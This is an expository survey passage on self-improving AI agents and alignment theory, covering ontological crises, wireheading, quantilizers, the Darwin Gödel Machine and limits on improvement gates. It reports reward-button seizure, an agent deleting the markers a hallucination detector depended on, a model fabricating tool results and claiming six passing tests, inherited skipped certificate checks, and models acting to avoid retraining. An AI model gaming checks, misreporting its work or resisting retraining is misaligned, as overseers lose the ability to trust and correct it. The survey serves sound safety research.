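Knowing exactly what the toddler wants doesn't tell the adult what to do about the sun's bath. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies a similar problem in agents that improve their own models. An ontological crisis happens when an agent defines its goal in terms of one model of the world and then adopts another. Suppose an agent trained in classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as a certain movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it no longer knows which states satisfy the goal.

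De Blanc proposes to translate the goal. For each state $s$ of the new model, a function $\phi$ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state $s'$ of the old one. The new utility is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

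To find $\phi$, a program searches for translations in both directions that let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of a step there and translates the result back, it should nearly match the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also predict the same observations. The best translation from ten runs gives the utilities in the third column below. The last column uses the same translation for a different goal, standing in the third cell from the left.

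| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Old goal: right end | Old goal: third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still goes there, but the agent that wanted the third cell now goes to the fourth, because that is now the cell next to the right end. Whoever gave it the goal may have meant "next to the right end" or "two steps from the left end". These were the same place in the old model, so the agent had no reason to distinguish them. The translation preserves the first meaning, but only someone who knew the purpose of the goal could tell whether that is correct.

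De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It applies only to models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also works best when the two models are similar, unlike the toddler's and an astronomer's models of the sun.

An agent can avoid the crisis by defining its goal in terms of its percepts, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent's builders care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for that.

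### Seizing the reward signal

Suppose the repair robot's makers can't define a working board but can recognise one. They press a button for each board they approve of, and the robot maximises the number of presses it records. It can repair 40 boards this week, or it can take over the button and record 1,000 presses without repairing anything.

| Plan | Presses recorded | Working boards |
|---|---|---|
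| Repair boards | 40 | 40 |
| Take over the button | 1,000 | 0 |

The robot takes over the button because that gets it 1,000 presses instead of 40. It may fully understand that its makers want working boards, but that knowledge affects its choice only if it changes the number of presses. This behavior is wireheading, which Bensinger also expected of AIXI.

The makers could guard the button with a device that gives a penalty of 100 for a failed attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the robot tries when

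$$1000q-100(1-q)>40$$

which means $q$ is above about 13%. The penalty therefore works only while the robot is not very good at defeating the device, and delegation is useful because the successor is more capable. Demski and Garrabrant consider a device that is itself intelligent and works out what rewards humans would want to give. A robot that understands the situation still has a reason to take control of it.

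They find a better solution in Daniel Dewey's 2011 idea of an observation-utility maximiser. The reward-seeking robot predicts what the device will output after each plan. Dewey's agent instead feeds its prediction of each plan's outcome into the device as it is now. In symbols, the two agents choose

$$\arg\max_a\mathbb E[r\mid a]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\arg\max_a\mathbb E[U(\text{outcome})\mid a]$$

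where $r$ is the future signal and $U$ is the present scoring function. The present device gives a score of 0 to an outcome in which the robot controls the button and no boards work, so the second agent repairs boards. The realistic agents in the goal-preservation theorems keep their goals for the same reason.

Demski and Garrabrant write that with this change the problem vanishes. They are right about the button, but whether the problem vanishes entirely depends on what the function scores. If it scores future camera images, the robot can score well by holding a photograph of working boards in front of the camera. To prevent this, the function must score what the robot believes about the boards themselves. The function then refers to the robot's model of the world, so the robot faces an ontological crisis whenever that model changes.

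### Learning the function from people

Somebody still has to supply $U$. Dewey's agents can learn it from a prior over possible utility functions and evidence that decides between them. If the evidence is what humans want, the agent first has to identify humans. Demski and Garrabrant warn that object recognition that is only good on average could bring back wireheading, presumably because the agent could find or make things it mistakes for satisfied humans.

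An agent that identifies humans correctly may still try to change what they want. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. Suppose the agent can satisfy someone's present wishes only to degree 0.6, but could satisfy them completely once they were on the drug. If it scores the future by the wishes the person will have then, it prefers to give them the drug. The hedonistic agent makes the same mistake, but with its own goal instead of another person's.

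If the agent scored everything by the wishes the person had before the drug, it would also ignore a change of mind that came from learning something. To treat the two kinds of change differently, it needs to know which changes the person would endorse.

Changing someone's answers may not require a drug. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about the rational answer to a choice puzzle after the experimenters argued for one side. An ordinary interviewer can vary the wording and order of questions to reduce these effects. But a capable successor could predict the answers to each version and ask the one that gives the person the wishes most convenient for the successor, as the adult did with the pyjamas.

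Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent may be manipulating people when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward function badly. This definition is plausible, but applying it requires already knowing that reward function.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the value of a situation from feedback it receives there, so corrupted feedback can make it overvalue that situation. Everitt and others proposed another approach, decoupled learning, in which the agent can get feedback about one situation while in another. For example, it could ask people who have never taken the drug what they think of a life devoted to it. This makes it possible to correct some corruption. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that the original agent may not know enough to judge the situations its successor can bring about, even if no one is influencing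 it.

### Goodhart's law

If the successor learns only roughly what its predecessor wants, it will optimise a proxy, an imperfect measure of the goal, and so be subject to Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can fail.

- **Regressional:** choosing a high proxy score also chooses a large error in the score.
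- **Extremal:** very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as before.
- **Causal:** raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, because the action breaks the connection between them.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals exploits the choice of proxy.

The regressional kind is unavoidable with an inexact measure but fairly mild. Suppose a board's inspection score is its quality plus a random error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance. A board with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. A robot that knows this can halve each score to get an estimate that is right on average, and a higher score still indicates higher expected quality. Demski and Garrabrant caution that this correction is often too hard to compute and requires a prior the robot can trust.

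With other kinds of error, the effect of strong optimisation depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extremely large, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If such gaps are common enough, optimising the proxy further can lead to worse results on the true goal.

A proxy can also fail because it leaves something out. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which every feature of the world uses up limited resources. Maximising a proxy drives each feature it omits to its lowest possible value, since any resources spent on that feature could have raised the proxy instead. Suppose the true goal is $x+y$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty, but the proxy counts only $x$. Neither can be negative, and resources require

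$$2^x+2^y\le20$$

Maximising the proxy leads to $x\approx4.25$ and $y=0$, a true value of 4.25. If the world started at $x=y=3$, its value has fallen from 6. But if it started at $x=y=2$, its value has risen slightly from 4, even though all the beauty is gone. Neth therefore argues that losing the omitted features isn't enough to show that optimising a proxy does harm.

Demski and Garrabrant think the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear in this order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A proxy that works for a weak predecessor may therefore fail for its successor, and tests on weaker systems may not reveal the problem.

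### Optimising less

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting this risk by limiting optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the proposal with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash. The alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution $P$ over actions, such as the actions human traders take. It ranks the actions by a proxy $V$, keeps only the top fraction $f$ and picks one of these at random according to $P$.

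To see why this helps, let $U$ be the true utility, and suppose the average error of $V$ under $P$ is at most $c$:

$$\sum_xP(x)\,|V(x)-U(x)|\le c$$

Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the quantilizer picks $x$. Discarding the lower actions multiplies the probability of each remaining action by $1/f$, so $Q(x)$ is never more than $P(x)/f$. The expected overestimate is therefore

$$\sum_xQ(x)\,[V(x)-U(x)]\le\frac1f\sum_xP(x)\,|V(x)-U(x)|\le\frac cf$$

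Suppose the repair robot knows 1,000 methods that human technicians use equally often, and $V$ is right about 999 of them. The remaining method has the highest score, 55, but it lets one faulty board out each week, which lowers its true value by 100. The average error is $100/1000=0.1$. The robot's makers know this average but don't know which methods $V$ is wrong about. With illustrative scores for the other methods, the makers can guarantee the following weekly values.

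| Fraction kept | Methods kept | Average score | Largest expected error, $c/f$ | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 30 | 0.1 | 29.9 |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 1 | 44 |
| 1% | 10 | 52 | 10 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 55 | 100 | −45 |

Keeping every method imitates the technicians, while keeping only the top one is ordinary maximisation, which is certain to choose the bad method. Keeping 10% gives the best guarantee here. If the makers decide in advance that they can accept an expected error of 2, they should set $f=0.1/2$, or 5%.

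*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains that this guarantee is the best possible when hidden effects can make an action much worse than it looks but not better. If hidden losses are limited, maximising the proxy may be better. If hidden benefits and losses can both be unlimited, and the makers know only their net average, a few huge benefits in the technicians' record might have offset huge losses. The quantilizer could discard the benefits and keep the losses, so only imitation has a guarantee.

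In practice, a trustworthy base distribution is hard to find, and $c$ is hard to estimate. Demski and Garrabrant also worry that lowering $f$ will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

### Why a quantilizer may build a maximiser

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilization tiles. A quantilizer ranks successors by $V$, as it ranks any other option. In the example, a successor that keeps the top 10% of methods scores 45, and one that maximises $V$ scores 55. The second is dangerous because $V$ may be wrong, but its score doesn't reflect this danger. The quantilizer's caution comes from how it chooses actions, not from its goal, so a successor can share the goal without being cautious.

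Suppose 2% of the options in the base distribution install a controller that maximises $V$. These options all score in the top 10%, so the quantilizer installs a maximiser with 20% probability, ten times as often as the technicians do. Each maximiser then uses the bad method every week.

The bound $c/f$ still holds, but the makers' estimate of $c$ has to include everything a successor will do. The maximisers raise $c$ from 0.1 to about 2, and the largest expected error at $f=10\%$ from 1 to about 20. The makers could instead give every option that builds or modifies an agent a probability of zero in the base distribution. The quantilizer would then never choose one, but it could not build a successor of any kind.

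## Testing a successor instead of proving it sound

A robot that can't prove anything useful about a new controller can still test it. It could let the controller repair 50 boards, count how many work afterwards, and keep the controller if it does better than the old one. Programmers accept most software changes in roughly this way. A trial doesn't require the robot to infer truth from provability, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. But the controller will keep working after the trial, and its results on 50 boards don't guarantee how it will perform later.

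### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. As *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the machine searches for proofs about its own program and may rewrite any part of it, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. If its proof system is sound, every rewrite it accepts meets this standard.

A machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement rejects many good changes. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing a program that scores 0 with one that scores 1 is an improvement. But the old program may score 0 because it runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that does. Moser and colleagues conclude that such a machine misses infinitely many improvements.

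Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, think that the improvements missed by requiring proof include most ordinary ones, not just contrived ones. For example, a tool that runs tests would probably help a coding program, but the effect depends on how the program's language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the model in another.

### Selection by benchmark

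The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces proof with experiment. It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The model never changes, and the agent can rewrite only the Python code around it, which contains the agent's instructions, tools and working methods. Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
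2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent doesn't have to score higher than its parent to join the archive, and every agent there keeps some chance of selection. This helped in the main run, where two agents in the line leading to the best agent scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended the line at round 4. The system can tolerate bad successors because it runs them in isolation and keeps their predecessors. A bad successor is riskier for the repair robot, which can't restore the boards that a bad controller has ruined.

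Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which consists of faults in real software, and 80 on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They then tested each winning agent on the other benchmark.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after evolving on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
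| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The language models in these runs are old, so the comparisons matter more than the scores. The best of 80 agents on a benchmark scores well partly by luck, so the last two rows show how agents did on a benchmark they did not evolve on. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that evolved there, but the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. The system also did worse when the original agent made all the modifications or when there was no archive.

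The design assumes that an agent good at programming tasks is also good at improving itself. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine drops this assumption. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

### A perfect score with the fault still there

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of running the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

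To detect invented tool results, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. After 150 rounds, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by finding and removing invented results. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications because it had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector could not identify them without the markers.

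Hiding the detector from the agents while they modified themselves made this kind of gaming less common but didn't eliminate it. The agents couldn't change the detector, but they could rewrite the code that produced the evidence it relied on. The experiment doesn't show that they intended to cheat, since a search that favours high scores will favour a change that games the detector however that change came about.

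A fault can also outlast the test that caused it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* reports an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that modifies its own improvement procedure. Some of the benchmark tasks involved websites with security certificates that no outside authority had confirmed. The system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

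### The limits of an automatic gate

These are failures of particular tests, but there is also a limit on all such tests. A gate is a program that takes an old agent and a proposed new one and always finishes by accepting or rejecting the change. It is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts every improvement. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is both, even for the simple score above.

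Suppose there were such a gate, and let $p$ be a program that outputs 0. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, allows a program $q$ to use its own description. We can therefore write a $q$ that runs the gate on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$, and then does this:

$$q\text{ outputs }\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q\\ 1 & \text{if the gate rejects } q\end{cases}$$

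The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects $q$. If it accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement. If it rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs do. They extend it to a gate that receives a program that generates proposals and only has to return one improvement if there is one. This easier task is also impossible, because the generator can include a proposal that depends on the gate's answer. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. If it were wrong at most a third of the time on every input, one could simulate all its possible random choices and take the majority answer, which would give the gate already shown to be impossible. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad proposal harder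 to build, but the proposal still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, since a human isn't a program of this kind.

This result concerns the worst case. A gate that fails only on programs that simulate it could still serve the repair robot very well, because a controller that miscounts boards does not simulate the gate. The result matters more as successors get better at predicting what their testers will accept.

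The impossibility no longer holds if the gate runs each program for at most $T$ steps, considers a limited number of proposals, and scores a program 1 only if it outputs 1 within those steps. The gate can then try every proposal and return the first that scores higher than the old program. A proposal that simulated this whole process would run out of time and score 0.

The guarantee now covers only the limited score, which can rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose there are ten kinds of board. The first controller can repair all of them, but each repair takes slightly longer than the trial allows. Each update makes the controller fast enough to repair one kind in time but unable to repair another.

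| Updates accepted | Kinds repaired within the time limit | Kinds repaired at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the gate's decisions is correct by its own standard, but after five updates the robot can repair only half of what it could at the start. This happens even though no program refers to itself or tries to deceive anyone. The loss resembles that of the imperfect optimiser whose successors fail only at steps to which it gives little weight. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost repairs. They leave open how fast the loss can grow if the successor adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

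### Updates that damage learning

A modification can also improve an agent's results on all the evidence it has but leave it unable to learn from more. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility–learning tension. Suppose the repair robot uses the sign of a polynomial to predict from one voltage reading whether a board works, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results on past boards. With 20 different readings, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any pattern of working and faulty boards, even one generated by coin tosses, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the robot will predict the next board correctly.

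The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of cases for which a family of rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. For polynomials of degree $d$ in one reading, it is $d+1$. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the VC dimension is finite for the collection of all rules it could come to use through its own modifications. The guarantee is that with enough examples, whatever process produces them, the agent will probably come close to the best rule available to it. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because infinitely many one-rule families, each with no flexibility, may together contain every rule.

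The agent in the model modifies itself only after proving that the change increases its immediate utility, so requiring a proof doesn't protect the agent if it proves the wrong thing.

They propose accepting a change only if it passes two checks. The new rule must belong to a collection of limited flexibility, chosen in advance, and the error on a separate set of test cases must fall by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one and $\tau$ is the improvement required. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\tau=0.01$, the measured error has to fall by at least 0.05. Even if the old rule's measured error was 0.02 too high and the new rule's was 0.02 too low, the true error has still fallen by at least 0.01. If the true error starts at 0.30 and can't go below 0.10, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

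This holds with high probability for cases drawn independently from one unchanging source. A self-modifying agent in the world will rarely have such cases. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Large neural networks often predict new cases far better than worst-case bounds of this kind suggest, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof that an agent will destroy its own ability to learn assumes a utility function that directly rewards flexibility.

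### Evidence about one update at a time

In the systems people now build, the language model usually stays fixed while the agent rewrites the surrounding code, or "harness". Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask when such a change is safe to adopt. The danger is that a change prompted by failures will spoil tasks the agent used to get right. Let $Z$ be the share of tasks the agent fails, $L$ what the change adds to its average reward through those tasks, and $\delta$ the largest average change on the remaining tasks. Then

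$$\text{overall gain}\;\ge\;L-(1-Z)\,\delta$$

If the robot fails on 30% of boards, and a new harness adds 0.10 to the overall average through these boards while changing results on the others by 0.05 on average, the gain is at least $0.10-0.7\cdot0.05=0.065$. Their rule estimates these quantities from a sample, subtracts a margin for error, and adopts the change only if the result is still positive. This keeps the probability of adopting a change that isn't an improvement below a limit set by the sampling errors.

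If the agent applies the rule at every update, the guaranteed gains add up, even when later updates depend on earlier ones. But each update needs its own evidence, because a new agent fails different tasks from its predecessor. Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which the first update succeeds but the resulting agent has no chance of producing another acceptable update.

Caution also limits improvement. Suppose the robot scores 1 for each board it repairs and 0 for each failure, and already repairs 95%. No change can raise its average score by more than 0.05. If the rule allows results on the other boards to change by 0.05 on average, it has to set aside $0.95\cdot0.05=0.0475$ for possible losses. Another 0.01 for error brings the total to 0.0575, which is more than any change can gain, so the rule can't approve even a perfect controller. A second rule, which measures the losses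 a change actually causes, can allow more improvement. But in the worst case, the number of trials any reliable rule needs grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one.

In their experiment on data-science problems, the agents attempted 288 modifications. Later, more thorough measurements indicated that about a third met a target for gains on failed tasks and stability on the rest. The validation procedure, which used 48 tasks, accepted two. The later estimates are uncertain, but extra runs supported the view that at least one rejected modification was a real improvement. A careful test can therefore be about as conservative as a demand for proof.

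### Measured drift

All these results concern performance. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) also tried to measure whether a system drifts from its intended goals. A small model, Qwen3-8B, worked on 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles of improvement each. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 on questions that test truthfulness. All 170 constraint violations occurred on the truthfulness questions, most often because the model made things up. The average drift index for each kind of task was between 0.32 and 0.36, below a limit of 0.44.

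This is weak evidence that goals survive self-modification. The model appears to have revised its answers, not its own code or weights. The index combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution, so a corrected mistake can count as drift. The procedure also stopped work on a task once the task's index passed the limit, which by itself helps keep the average index down. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable result, 27.5% and 91.5%.

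### A fixed top level

People disagree about whether the Löbian obstacle matters for systems like these. One argument that it doesn't is that a self-improving system can have a fixed top level that decides which modifications to keep. Everything below that level can be rewritten. The top level never has to approve its own successor, so it never needs a proof that its own standard is sound. Only the people who wrote it have to trust it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has this structure, since its agents can't alter the procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive.

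But a fixed top level also limits what the system can become. Zhang and colleagues kept theirs fixed to save computing power, but they suspect that this slows the system's progress and would like later versions to modify it. They also suggest including an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest. A system could probably have both only if its designers divided the top level and decided which part the system could safely modify.

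Wang and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on this point. An agent that chooses changes for their utility may have reason to weaken the gate that limits it, so the gate needs protection. Its designers can make it unchangeable, enforce it from outside, or require every new gate to preserve the same limit on flexibility. The last option leads to a regress, which they don't claim to solve. It is milder than the Löbian regress, though, because the old gate may be able to check a numerical limit directly, much as the repair robot could approve a successor that followed a fixed list of measurements. If the gate had to approve any equally good judge of improvements, the original problem would return.

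Keeping the top level's code fixed isn't enough either. The detector of invented tool results never changed, but an agent evaded it by changing the detector's input. Calling the top level "fixed" assumes that the agent can affect it only through the intended channel, which is the Cartesian assumption applied to the judge.

The sceptics seem right that the obstacle in its literal form doesn't affect systems that accept changes on test results. A fixed top level may well be enough for as long as its makers want to keep it and can protect the evidence it relies on. The theory of tiling agents becomes relevant if they want the system to improve its own standards of judgement.

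### Language models and the Cartesian assumption

Unlike AIXI, a current language model can state a hypothesis in which something overwrites its policy. It can explain that it is a neural network, that its developers adjusted its weights during training, and that further training would change what it does. In some experiments, models have acted in ways that would help them avoid retraining. In this sense, the models don't represent themselves as outside the world, although the reinforcement learning used to train them usually relies on that Cartesian assumption.

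A language model could describe its training faultlessly and still, like joint AIXI, plan without using what it knows about itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't show whether a model would use that knowledge, because it presents self-modification as an ordinary programming job, with a folder of code and a problem to solve. A benchmark determines what happens to the result, so the agent never has to consider whether its successor will share its goals.

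The invented tool results show another difference from the Cartesian picture. AIXI's percepts come only from the environment, but a language model reads its own earlier output and its tools' results as one text, and it can write something that looks just like a result. It may then treat the invented result as an observation, as the model did when it explained what its six invented tests had verified.
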